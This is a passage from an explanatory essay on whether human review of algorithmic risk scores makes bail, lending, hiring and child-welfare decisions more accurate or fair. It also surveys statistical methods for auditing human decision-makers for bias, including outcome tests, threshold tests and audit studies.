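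Green cites experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm if they had to write down their own preliminary decision before seeing its output. This takes longer, since the officer has to read the file first, but it prevents her from simply agreeing with the score.

Public pressure seems to do less. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that, just before the vote, judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed. The judges had a strong reason to avoid an embarrassing release, but that didn't make them better at choosing which recommendations to follow.

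An organisation could also limit overrides to people who are good at them, but these people are hard to identify. In the bail study, judges who did well against the tool in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise. But if a bank officer makes 50 overrides and 30 turn out to be right, her true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%, so the bank wouldn't know whether she was helping. The bail study had far more data on most judges, and its estimates were still too imprecise to assess individuals reliably.

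Green proposes instead that agencies prove review works before they rely on it. An agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and show evidence that the proposed oversight is effective and that the algorithm improves human decisions. It would then publish the justification, and could use the algorithm only after public review and democratic approval. Green would not allow a tool that is untrustworthy or violates fundamental rights, even with a human in charge.

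This requires evidence for what most oversight laws assume. The best evidence comes from using a tool, as in Dane County, but if the requirement were applied strictly, an agency couldn't run such a trial because it would need the results first. It could start with old cases whose outcomes it knows, then ask for permission to run a limited trial. That would be slow and expensive for a small council, though probably cheaper than the $20 million settlement with people MiDAS had falsely accused, which the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) describes.

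A bank could run a simpler test at any time by mixing test files into its officers' normal work and deliberately giving some of them wrong recommendations, as the hotline did by accident. It could count both the errors the officers catch and the good recommendations they reject, and it would have the results in days instead of waiting years to see who repays. But it can plant only the kinds of mistake it has already thought of. If it hasn't noticed that its income data are out of date, for example, it won't test whether officers catch the errors that result.

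## Does human review make decisions fairer?

A reviewer can make a model's decisions more accurate and still widen the gap in approval rates between two groups. Suppose the bank's model gives 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B the same 12% risk of default, and recommends refusing all 200. In each group, 20 people have just started better-paid jobs that aren't in the model's data, and the bank should approve them. The loan officer finds and approves all 20 in group A but only five in group B. All 25 of her overrides are correct, and the number of mistakes falls from 40 to 15. But applicants with the same score now have a 20% chance of approval in group A and a 5% chance in group B.

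This can happen even if the officer doesn't dislike group B. She may spend longer with group A applicants, as the Princeton students did with white interviewees, and so hear about more of their new jobs.

The reverse is also possible. If the model approves 70% of group A and 55% of group B, an officer could close the gap by refusing 15 in every 100 group A applicants at random. The bank would lose good customers, and nobody in group B would be better off. In general:

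final gap = model's gap + net overrides in A − net overrides in B

A group's net overrides are the number of refusals the officer changes to approvals minus the number of approvals she changes to refusals, as a percentage of the group's applicants. Whether the overrides are right does not affect the gap.

### Kentucky's bail judges

The best evidence that overrides can widen a gap in real decisions comes from Kentucky, where judges set bail within 24 hours of an arrest, usually in a few minutes. A court officer scores each defendant with a checklist. For example, having no verified local address adds two points, and a new charge while another case is pending adds seven. A score of up to 5 is low risk, 6 to 13 moderate, and 14 or more high. A law that took effect in June 2011 recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without demanding money. Judges could still demand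 money, but they had to give a reason (Albright, 2019, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*).

High-risk defendants got no new recommendation, so the economist Alex Albright used them as a comparison group. In a 2024 draft covering about 142,000 decisions, Albright estimated that the recommendation raised the rate of bail without money by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, the rate was about 30% for both groups.

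Black defendants had higher scores on average, so some racial gap would have appeared even if the judges had followed every recommendation. Albright estimated that this gap would have been 3.3 points. The actual gap was 9.3 points, and the judges' departures from the recommendations account for the other six. Among defendants whose scores were low enough for the recommendation to apply, white defendants were also more likely to get lenient bail than Black defendants with the same score.

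Most of the racial difference arose because judges who saw more Black defendants followed the recommendation less often for all defendants, rather than because individual judges treated Black defendants more harshly. When Albright allowed each judge to have their own response to the law, the difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant.

Suppose one judge works in a county with 950 white and 50 Black defendants and grants lenient bail to 60% of each group. A second judge works in a county with 500 of each and grants it to 40% of each group. Each judge treats the two groups alike, but across both counties 53% of white defendants get lenient bail and only 42% of Black defendants do. Training the judges to be impartial would not close this gap, because they already are. To close it, the courts would have to agree on how closely to follow the algorithm's recommendations.

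Some judges may still have treated similar defendants differently. In the 2019 analysis, which covered only men, a racial gap remained among moderate-risk defendants even when Albright compared decisions by the same judge in the same month. She suggested that judges might interpret the same "moderate" label differently depending on the defendant's race.

It is less clear why judges with more Black defendants resisted the recommendation. Albright (2025) argues in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that a recommendation protects a judge from blame if a released defendant commits a crime, though that paper examines the law's overall effect, not race. Her earlier draft suggests that judges may feel less protected in racially mixed places. This is plausible but hard to test, because the relationship was no longer statistically significant once she controlled for whether a county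 was rural, so something else about city courts could be responsible.

The law's effect also faded, with more than half of its initial impact gone by early 2016, according to research by the law professor Megan Stevenson described in The Intercept (2020). The gap that Albright measured up to 2013 may have changed since.

Kentucky's tool produced a smaller racial gap than the state's judges did, and evidence from Virginia is similar. *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models* (2023) estimates that Virginia's risk tool misclassified Black defendants more often than white ones, and that the disparity was even larger for the judicial officers who check the tool's assessments.

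### Overseeing a model that discriminates

Article 14 of the AI Act relies on human overseers to limit risks to fundamental rights, including discrimination. To test whether they do, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues.

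The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and played a game in which they received money and chose how much to repay. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of model. The "generic" models could use gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models, which could use neither, were about 85% accurate, compared with 91–92% for the generic ones, so an employer or bank that cared only about accuracy would have chosen the models that discriminated.

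Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, with a generic model, a fair model or no model to help them. Their pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose did. The researchers told those with a generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made little difference. The professionals were as likely to follow a generic model as a fair one. They tended to favour women when they had no model. This preference disappeared when they used the fair model, but they discriminated against women when they used the generic one. The generic model also led them to discriminate against Italians, and the fair model did not reduce nationality bias.

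The reviewers often overrode the models. Even when a model rated one applicant far above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Their overrides partly reflected their own preferences for one gender or nationality, but the model still influenced them enough to reverse the direction of gender discrimination.

The experiment was artificial, since adding up numbers stood in for a real job and nobody could interview an applicant. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. This suggests that overseers in a real company could be even less willing to object. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, Joint Research Centre, 2025) concludes that individual oversight isn't enough and recommends clearer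 guidelines on overrides, continuous monitoring of outcomes, and giving decision-makers data on their own possible biases.

A laboratory study at the University of Washington had a similar result for race. Participants picked three of five job candidates to interview, and their choices mirrored the bias in simulated AI recommendations, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*.

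### How a risk score changes the decision

People can also introduce bias through how they respond to an algorithm's scores. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen asked people to predict how defendants would behave if released before trial, and showed some of them an algorithm's prediction. Seeing it led participants to raise their estimates of risk for Black defendants and lower them for white defendants. The participants were ordinary people online, and judges may behave differently. But participants earned more for accurate predictions, so they had a reason to treat the score the same way for every defendant.

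Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, examined how people use their own predictions to make decisions. In an experiment with 2,140 laypeople, risk scores made predictions more accurate but also made participants more sensitive to risk when deciding whom to detain. This increased sensitivity raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%.

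This can happen even if the reviewer treats both groups alike. Suppose 20% of defendants in group A are high risk and 40% in group B are. A judge who sees no scores detains 10% of low-risk defendants and 30% of high-risk ones, so she detains 14% of group A and 18% of group B. Once she sees the scores, she detains 5% of low-risk defendants and 45% of high-risk ones. The rates are now 13% and 21%, and the gap has doubled from four points to eight. Whether this is unfair depends partly on why a larger share of group B is high risk. If the police arrest its members more readily, the judge is now giving more weight to that difference in policing.

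### When hiding group membership backfires

The fair models in the European experiment did not use gender or nationality as inputs. Leaving out such information is common, and it ensures that two people who differ only in their group get the same result if software makes the decision alone. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) shows mathematically that leaving it out can have the opposite effect when a person makes the final decision.

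The argument concerns a decision-maker who exaggerates a real difference between groups. Suppose that among applicants with otherwise identical files, the risk of default is 9% in group A and 11% in group B, but the loan officer believes the difference is six points rather than two. A model that ignores group membership predicts a 10% risk for everyone. The officer accepts 10% as the right average, but because the prediction doesn't reflect any difference between the groups, she adjusts it to 7% for group A and 13% for group B.

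A model that uses group membership gives 9% and 11%, and this does contradict her belief. In a simple version of the theory, with equal numbers of past cases from each group, the average gap in her estimates becomes:

gap = (1 − w) × believed gap + w × true gap

w = nτ² ÷ (nτ² + 2σ²)

Here w is the weight she gives the model, n is the number of past cases behind it, τ² measures how unsure she is of her beliefs, and σ² measures how much individual outcomes vary. More data or less confidence in her beliefs moves her closer to the truth. If w is three quarters, the gap falls to 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 2 = 3 points.

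| Who decides | Gap if the model ignores group | Gap if the model uses group |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0 points | 2 points |
| Officer who sees the model's figure | 6 points | 3 points |

Hiding group membership makes the estimates less accurate whether the bank automates the decision or an officer makes it. It removes the gap between groups when the decision is automated, but widens it when the officer decides.

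The result holds only if the officer is mistaken but willing to learn. Correct figures won't help if she simply dislikes group B, or if she is too certain of her belief for any data to change it. The figures will also be wrong if the model learned from biased records. Discrimination law may bar a lender from using this remedy.

Gillis and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 1,241 people guessed how test-takers had done in maths, given each test-taker's gender, age and education. Each participant also saw the average score of earlier test-takers, either for men and women together or for the relevant gender. Women had done slightly better than men overall, but participants who saw the combined averages guessed that women had done worse. Those who saw separate averages guessed that men and women had done about equally well.

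This seems to confirm the theory, but the preliminary results are more complicated. Participants who saw the combined averages gave about equal ratings to men and women of the same age and education. They had apparently misjudged how education relates to maths scores for each gender, rather than thinking a woman was worse than a man with a similar background. For these matched pairs, separate averages made the guesses more accurate but widened the gap between men and women. The same information can therefore make decisions more or less equal, depending on whether we compare whole groups or similar individuals.

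### The opposing evidence from child welfare

In a study of a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues found that human review can make decisions more equal. They compared four years of decisions by the staff who screen calls with those the algorithm's scores alone would have produced. The gap between Black and white children in the rate of investigations would have been 20% with the algorithm alone, but was 9% with the staff's decisions. The staff reduced the gap by "making holistic risk assessments and adjusting for the algorithm's limitations", an explanation Pruss (2023) quotes in *Ghosting the Machine*.

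This is strong evidence that reviewers can reduce a disparity, because these were real decisions by experienced staff. It fits the earlier finding that hotline workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. But the algorithm advised staff and never decided cases alone, so the 20% is hypothetical. The comparison also can't show whether staff were fairer with the tool than without it.

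A smaller gap in investigations isn't necessarily fairer, either. An investigation can protect a child from abuse or put an innocent family through months of distress. The staff may have corrected an injustice by dropping needless investigations of Black families, or they may have unjustly overlooked Black children in danger. Selective labels, the same problem as in the bail study, make it hard to tell which happened.

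### What decides the direction

Human review can produce a larger gap than either the model or the reviewers would produce alone, so review doesn't always help even when the reviewers are fairer than the model. In the European experiment, the gender gap after review fell roughly between the model's gap and the reviewers' own. In Kentucky, judges had treated Black and white defendants about equally before the law, and following every recommendation would have produced a gap of 3.3 points, but judges using the tool produced a gap of 9.3 points. Testing the judges and the tool separately would have missed most of the problem. The John Deutsch Institute's *Fairness in AI-Assisted Decisions* (2026) likewise warns against treating an algorithm's fairness as a question about the model alone.

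Whether human review makes decisions fairer probably depends a great deal on what information the reviewer has. The professionals in the European experiment had the same facts about applicants as the generic model, so they had little to base an override on except their own preferences. The hotline staff, by contrast, could hear the caller. The best 10% of bail judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues tended to use relevant facts that the tool ignored, and they beat the tool on fairness as well as accuracy.

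Extra information is not enough by itself, though. Kentucky's judges also heard details that weren't in the score, but some were less willing to follow the recommendation, and those judges handled more of the Black defendants. A bank could have the same problem if its strictest officers work at the branches where most group B applicants apply. It should compare overrides for applicants with the same score, both across the bank and within each officer's files. If a gap between the groups appears only across the bank, its branches need a common policy. If one officer approves 20% of group A and 5% of group B at the same score, the bank should check whether she asked both groups about their jobs.

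## How can a model test human decisions for bias?

If a bank finds that a loan officer approves 20% of group A applicants and 5% of group B applicants with the same score, it could ask her why, but Kleinberg and colleagues doubt that it would learn much, even if she answered honestly. They describe experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley in which people were less likely to help a stranger when more bystanders were present. When asked, the participants persistently denied that the other people had influenced them. The officer could likewise be sincere but wrong about the effect of an applicant's ethnicity.

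### Inspecting a rule or measuring a person

Kleinberg and colleagues argue that a statistical model is easier to examine than a person. Its builders' choices of outcome, inputs and training procedure determine the model, so any discrimination by the model must come from one of those choices. An auditor with the records can change one choice at a time and see how the model's results change.

Suppose a data-entry firm selects applicants with a model that predicts how many hours they will work, and 30% of the people it selects are women. An auditor retrains the model on the same past workers to predict how much data they enter, and the share of women selected rises to 45%. The choice of outcome accounts for the 15-point difference, and the firm has to explain why it chose to predict hours rather than output. The auditor can also build her own model from the firm's data. If it predicts much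 better than the firm's model, the firm was either careless or hiding something.

This kind of audit can fail. A model that isn't given race can still use a close correlate, such as neighbourhood, and a model trained to predict managers' past hiring decisions will learn their biases. The argument also applies less well to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Jung and colleagues point out that nobody fully understands the training of these models, and that their hiring recommendations may not match any valid estimate of productivity. An auditor can still change the name on a CV and run the model again, but she may not find a clearly stated outcome to question.

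Two proposals draw on the argument from transparency. One replaces the officer's judgement with a rule that auditors can inspect, and the other keeps the officer and uses a model as a benchmark for her decisions. The argument supports replacement more directly, because if the officer still decides, an auditor can only infer her reasons from the pattern of her decisions. But replacing her means losing whatever she notices that the model doesn't, such as the applicant's new job, and the law sometimes requires a human to decide. An organisation that keeps its officers has to assess them from their decisions, which is difficult.

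### Why approval rates are not enough

The simplest check is a *benchmark test*, which compares how often each group gets a favourable decision. A gap could come from bias or from differences in income. An auditor can instead compare loan applicants with the same income, savings and repayment history, but this works only if the auditor has everything relevant that the loan officer knew. *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (2017) gives an example from policing. A benchmark test can indicate discrimination where there is none if evasive drivers are more likely to carry drugs, evasiveness differs between groups, and nobody records it.

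Small samples are another obstacle. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a firm that has hired 10 people for a job in five years, when 20 qualifications might matter. There would be too few matched pairs to compare.

Adjusting for everything on file can also hide discrimination. In the *Griggs* case, comparing only workers with the same education would have made the power company's diploma requirement look harmless, even though it excluded many Black workers. The legal scholar Ian Ayres calls this *included-variable bias*.

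Jung and colleagues measured how much it matters, using 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. In each stop, officers decided whether to frisk the person for weapons.

| What the analysts adjusted for | Extra frisks of Black and Hispanic pedestrians, compared with white pedestrians |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13–14 percentage points |
| Everything recorded before the frisk | 3–4 points |
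| Only the estimated risk of carrying a weapon | About 15 points |

The middle row adjusts for factors like "furtive movements", which officers recorded more often for some groups but which predicted weapons poorly. The bottom row uses *risk-adjusted regression*, which estimates each person's risk of carrying a weapon from all the recorded facts, then compares frisk rates among people with the same estimated risk, without adjusting for anything else. The resulting gap is slightly larger than the raw one because stopped white pedestrians were more likely to have a weapon, yet officers frisked them less.

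The officers also knew things that they didn't write down, so the risk estimates must be partly wrong. To test how much this could matter, the researchers deleted 20 tick-box entries about the circumstances of each stop and estimated the risks again. If the original estimates were wrong by as much as this changed them, the gap would still be at least 7.5 points. This is a sensible way to deal with missing information, but it needs an outcome and detailed records, and many employers, unlike banks, have neither.

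### The outcome test

Gary Becker, the economist behind the idea of taste-based discrimination, proposed testing for bias by looking at the results of decisions. If a bank's borrowers from group B repay more often than its borrowers from group A, the bank has presumably been demanding more of group B. An auditor can run this test without knowing what the loan officer knew about each applicant.

To define the test precisely, suppose a judge estimates each defendant's risk R, the probability that he will miss court or be arrested again. She releases him if his risk is below a threshold t, which may depend on his group g:

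release if R < t(g)

She is biased against group B if t(B) is lower than t(A), because she then detains people in group B at a risk she accepts in group A. An auditor can't see her thresholds, but he can see how often the people she released went on to fail:

failure rate of group g = average of R among members of g with R < t(g)

The *outcome test* treats a lower failure rate as a sign of a stricter threshold. But the failure rate also depends on how many very safe people each group contains, which has nothing to do with the judge. Suppose she uses a threshold of 20% for everyone:

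| | Released defendants with 5% risk | Released defendants with 15% risk | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Group B | 80% | 20% | 7% |

An auditor using the outcome test would wrongly conclude that the decision-maker was stricter with group B. The test measures the average person on one side of the threshold, whereas bias affects people close to it. Statisticians call this the problem of *infra-marginality*.

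The test can also miss real bias. Suppose the judge releases members of group A whose risk is below 20% and members of group B whose risk is below 12%. If the people she releases have an average risk of 10% in both groups, both will have a failure rate of 10% and the auditor will find no bias. Yet she detains defendants with a 15% risk if they belong to group B and releases them if they belong to group A.

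Approval and failure rates together can suggest bias against the wrong group. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, construct two imaginary towns where police search drivers for drugs and other contraband. In both towns, they search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and find contraband on 39% of the red drivers and 44% of the blue drivers they search. In one town, officers search red drivers when the chance of finding contraband is above 30% and blue drivers when it is above 35%, so they are harsher on red drivers. In the other, the thresholds are 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue drivers, so officers are harsher on blue drivers. The rates match despite the different thresholds because the towns also differ in how easily officers can distinguish guilty drivers from innocent ones in each group. More data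 of the same kind would not help an auditor tell the towns apart.

### Estimating the threshold itself

Simoiu and colleagues' repair is the *threshold test*, which tries to estimate the thresholds directly. It assumes that searches happen in three steps:

1. A driver has some probability of carrying contraband, drawn from a curve that describes drivers of that race stopped by that police department.
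2. Officers search the driver if the probability is above their threshold for that race.
3. A search finds contraband with exactly that probability.

A computer then looks for the curves and thresholds that would best reproduce the real search rates and success rates. The researchers applied this to 4.5 million traffic stops by 100 police departments in North Carolina, with drivers in four racial or ethnic groups. Each of the 400 combinations of group and department has three unknowns, two for its curve and one for its threshold. That makes 1,200 unknowns, but the data contain only 800 rates. The researchers therefore assumed that each curve combines one effect for the driver's group with another for the department, which cuts the number of unknowns to 606.

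Data from Raleigh show why the extra work can matter. Police searched 4% of the Black drivers they stopped and 2% of the white drivers. They found contraband in 16% of searches of Black drivers and 13% of searches of white drivers, which the outcome test treats as bias against white drivers. The threshold test indicated bias against Black drivers. It estimated that officers searched Black drivers when the chance of finding something was above 6%, and white drivers when it was above 9%. Searches prompted by an officer seeing suspected contraband were three times as common in stops of Black drivers. Those searches usually succeed more often than others, so they could raise the average success rate for Black drivers even if officers also searched many of them on weak grounds.

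Simoiu and colleagues admit that it is hard to be sure which test is right about Raleigh. If officers search more readily at night, and stop a larger share of Black drivers at night, the effect of the hour could appear as racial bias in the threshold test. The result also depends on the assumed shape of the curves, which the data alone can't confirm. The test also takes considerable statistical knowledge to run properly, which *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) gives as a reason few practitioners use it.

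Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, propose a much simpler fix: run both the benchmark test and the outcome test, and accept the result only if they agree. They prove that this works under one condition. For example, suppose a bank making loans is no stricter with group B than with group A. If group B is safer, the bank will approve its members at least as often as group A's. If group B is riskier, its approved members will default at least as often as group A's. So if group B has both lower approval and lower default rates, the bank must be stricter with it.

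In the bail example, if the judge released 92% of group B and 80% of group A, the two tests would give conflicting results, and an auditor would be right not to accuse her of bias against group B.

The condition is that group B's share of the people at each level of risk steadily rises, or steadily falls, as risk increases. Gaebler and Goel found that this was roughly true in data on lending, law school admissions, bail and police stops. It is likely to fail if the decision-maker knows much more about one group than the other. Suppose the bank has so little information about group B that it gives every member the same 8% risk of default. It knows group A well, and gives 60% of that group a risk of 4% and the rest 14%. If the bank approves everyone with a risk below 10%, it approves all of group B, who default at 8%, and 60% of group A, who default at 4%. Group A has a lower approval rate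 and a lower default rate, so both tests wrongly indicate bias against group A.

The combined test also gives only the direction of the bias, not its size. It still seems the best starting point for an organisation with basic records, because an auditor can run it using four percentages.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

The bank has repayment records only for the people it lent to, so it is also hard for an auditor to tell whether it refused the right people. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017).

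The missing outcomes affect some comparisons more than others. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a small-loans company as a graduate student. If an officer had approved a loan that the model would have refused, the repayment record showed whether the officer or the model was right, but loans that the officer had refused and the model would have approved had no repayment record because they were never made.

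Suppose officers refuse 300 of 1,000 applicants, and the model would have approved 100 of those 300. On those 100 applicants, the model would have made 100 more mistakes than the officers if all of them would have defaulted, and 100 fewer if all would have repaid.

The officers may have refused some applicants because of something they said in an interview, so researchers can't safely assume that refused applicants would have repaid as often as approved ones who look the same on paper. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such private information gives misleading evaluations. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) explains that if the decision-maker saw more than the records contain, researchers can generally calculate only a range of possible answers unless they make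 stronger assumptions.

Selective labels can also bias the model used to test the decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a manager who feels threatened by very competent women, so he hires women only if they interviewed badly. A model trained on his employees' performance will underestimate women, because the data leaves out the good candidates he rejected. An auditor who used that model would conclude that he was right to hire so few women.

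*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes another approach, which fills in a missing outcome as a failure if several decision-makers consistently rejected the case. This may be reasonable for predicting risk, but in a bias audit it assumes that the rejections were justified, which is what the auditor is trying to check. If all the officers share a prejudice against group B, their refusals will go into the data as defaults.

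A bank can observe some of the missing outcomes by lending to a random sample of people it would normally refuse. If it made 200 such loans of €8,000 and 15% of the borrowers defaulted, it would lose at most €240,000 in principal and learn a lot about whether the people it refuses would repay. A court can't release dangerous defendants as an experiment, so researchers have to find another source of variation in who is released.

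### Lenient and strict judges

When a court assigns cases more or less at random, as in the bail study by Angelova and colleagues, lenient judges release some defendants whom strict judges would have detained, so researchers can observe what those defendants do after release.

Suppose two judges each receive 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 90 fail. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 72 fail. We can test whether a model would have chosen better than the strict judge by taking the lenient judge's 900 and removing the 100 with the highest risk scores. If 40 of those 100 failed, the remaining 800 include 50 failures, compared with the strict judge's 72.

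| | Released | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 900 | 90 | 10% |
| Strict judge | 800 | 72 | 9% |
| Lenient judge's releases without the model's 100 riskiest | 800 | 50 | 6.25% |

At the same release rate, choices made with the model's help lead to 22 fewer failures than the strict judge's choices. Every outcome is known, because the lenient judge released everyone in the bottom row. Researchers call this method *contraction*. It can only simulate a policy stricter than the lenient judge's. It also keeps her decision to detain the first 100 people, so it tests a combination of judge and model.

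The same figures can be used to look for bias. The lenient judge released 100 more people than the strict judge and had 18 more failures, so the people whom only she would release fail at a rate of:

(90 − 72) ÷ (900 − 800) = 18%

An auditor can calculate the risk of people near the detention threshold, whom the ordinary outcome test can't isolate, separately for each group. If the risk is 18% for group A and 9% for group B, the judges are detaining members of group B at lower risk.

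Gaebler and Goel call this approach statistically compelling, but it works only where cases are assigned to judges almost at random and records show who decided each one. It assumes that the lenient judge would have released everyone the strict judge did. If the strict judge is unusually relaxed about drug cases, the 18% mixes different kinds of people. The approach also needs a lot of data, because with 1,000 defendants per judge, chance alone could move the 18% by about 24 points either way. With 100,000 defendants at each level of leniency, that margin falls to about two points.

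Relying only on the most lenient decision-maker wastes some of the evidence. D'Amour explains how the team behind the Dane County bail trial gets a narrower range by using both halves of a randomised trial. In a trial of two lending policies, for example, the analyst looks at the applicants the model would approve. She takes the known repayments from whichever policy revealed more repayments, and the known defaults from whichever revealed more defaults. She can't count the same applicant twice, since nobody both repays and defaults.

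### Predicting the decision

A model can also learn to predict the judge's decision instead of the defendant's behavior. This avoids selective labels, because the court records a decision in every case. If facts that should be irrelevant help to predict the decision, they may be influencing the judge.

*Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law* applies the idea to half a million US asylum decisions by 441 judges. It proposes measuring how well a model can predict each decision before the judge has heard the case. If the model is nearly always right at that stage, the hearing can't be changing many outcomes. That is worrying but doesn't prove bias. An applicant's nationality, for example, is known in advance and can matter legally, since some countries are much more dangerous than others. The auditor still has to decide which facts a judge ought to ignore.

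Researchers can test a judge for bias by comparing a model that predicts the judge's detention decisions with one that predicts whether defendants miss court dates. If an out-of-state address strongly predicts detention but not missed court dates, the judge is giving it too much weight. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained an algorithm to predict bail judges' decisions and concluded that judges respond to noise as if it were a signal.

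An irrelevant fact can also predict decisions because it is correlated with a relevant one. In a famous study of parole hearings, the share of favourable rulings started at about 65%, fell almost to zero just before the judges' food break, and returned to about 65% afterwards. The researchers suggested that the judges were mentally exhausted. *Testing discrimination in practice* treats the study as a warning about confounding, meaning that something else could explain the pattern. The cases weren't in random order, and critics pointed out that prisoners without a lawyer tended to come last in each session.

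### Changing only the group signal

The most direct way to test whether group membership affects a decision is to change the group and keep everything else the same. An auditor can do this with software by editing one entry, but testing people requires an *audit study*, in which researchers create pairs of applicants who differ only in a signal of their group.

Ian Ayres and Peter Siegelman sent 38 testers to about 150 car dealerships to bargain for a new car. The testers were similar in age and education, wore similar clothes, arrived in similar rented cars and followed a script. Dealers' final offers were about $1,100 higher for Black men than for white men. Other researchers have sent employers CVs identical except for a name that sounds Black or white.

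Because this design needs no data on outcomes and makes no assumptions about risk, it gives clear evidence of direct discrimination. But an employer who rejects a name might be reacting to race, to the social class the name suggests, or to its unfamiliarity. Matching applicants closely can also miss some discrimination. If the dealers had treated Black customers worse because of how some of them dress, the identical clothes would have hidden it. The method also can't detect a neutral rule that excludes more of one group, because both members of a pair would either meet the rule or fail it.

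The bank could run a similar test without actors by training a model to imitate an officer's past decisions, then changing the group entry and checking whether the model's decision changes. But the model learns only what went together in the files. If more group B applicants gave confused answers in interviews, and nobody recorded this, the model will link the resulting refusals to their group. To learn how the officer reacts to the signal itself, someone has to show her new files.

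### What each design needs

| Design | Data | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark test | Decisions by group | The groups are equally qualified, or the records show every relevant difference |
| Risk-adjusted regression | Detailed files, decisions, some outcomes | Errors in the estimated risks are not too large |
| Outcome test | Outcomes of favourable decisions, by group | The people approved in each group have a similar spread of risk |
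| Threshold test | Decision and success rates for many groups and offices | Risks follow the assumed curves |
| Benchmark and outcome tests combined | Decisions and outcomes by group | One group's share rises or falls steadily with risk |
| Lenient and strict decision-makers | Decisions and outcomes for each decision-maker, many cases | Random assignment; lenient judges release everyone strict ones would |
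| Predicting the decision | Detailed files and decisions | The auditor knows which facts should not matter |
| Changing the group signal | Matched applications or trained testers | The signal conveys group membership and little else |

Our bank could try nearly all of these. It has files, decisions and repayment records, and it could assign applications to its officers at random and compare the strict officers with the lenient ones. It could also add pairs of test files that differ only in a group signal. A refused applicant who suspects bias has far fewer options. She or a campaign group could send the bank matched applications, but they would need the bank's data for almost everything else in the table.

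## What have audits of judges, doctors and recruiters found?

Researchers have audited bail judges more thoroughly than any other group, mainly because courts keep detailed records and often assign cases almost at random. The evidence about recruiters is more limited because employers rarely know how a rejected applicant would have done the job.

### Whom New York's judges released

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg and colleagues tested whether an algorithm could make better decisions than New York City's judges about which defendants to release before trial. The judges had to predict whether each defendant would fail to appear in court. The researchers used 758,027 of these decisions, from arrests between November 2008 and November 2013. They trained an algorithm on the defendants who had been released, then used differences in leniency between judges to compare the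 algorithm's choices with the judges' choices.

The algorithm did much better than the judges. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that following the algorithm could have cut crime, which here mostly means missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. Alternatively, the city could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without any increase in crime. Both gains come from changing who is in jail. Jailing one defendant with a 60% risk of missing court prevents as many missed dates, on average, as jailing six with a 10% risk each.

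The judges had most trouble with the riskiest defendants. They released defendants with a 75% risk at nearly the same rate as those with a 48% risk. Stricter judges did not solve this problem, because the additional people they jailed came from all risk levels.

In their later article on discrimination, Kleinberg and colleagues attribute much of the judges' error to how they weighed the current charge. Judges treated too many people arrested for felonies as high risk and too many arrested for misdemeanours as low risk, and they gave too little weight to prior records. A shoplifter who has skipped court four times might therefore go home while a first-time defendant on a felony charge stays in jail, even if the shoplifter is much less likely to return to court.

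About 50,000 people spent time in the city's jails each year, so a 42% reduction would have kept about 20,000 people out of jail. Most would have been Black or Hispanic, since these two groups accounted for nearly 90% of jail stays. That is a strong reason to correct the error, but it isn't evidence that the judges were racially biased, because a judge who gives too much weight to felony charges for everyone will do the most harm to whichever group the police arrest most often.

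### Could the judges have had good reasons?

A judge who jails someone the algorithm rates as low risk may have learned something in the courtroom, or she may care about something other than missed court dates. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, points out that the New York comparison pooled all the judges, which required assuming that they shared the same priorities and the same kind of private information. He tests each judge separately to see whether any combination of priorities and private information could make her decisions consistent with an accurate view of risk.

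Without further assumptions, the answer is always yes, because a judge might prefer to jail exactly the people she jailed. Rambachan therefore assumes that some facts, such as earlier missed court dates, matter to a judge only because they help her predict risk. He also needs an upper limit on how often the detained defendants would have missed court, which he calculates from the cases of more lenient judges.

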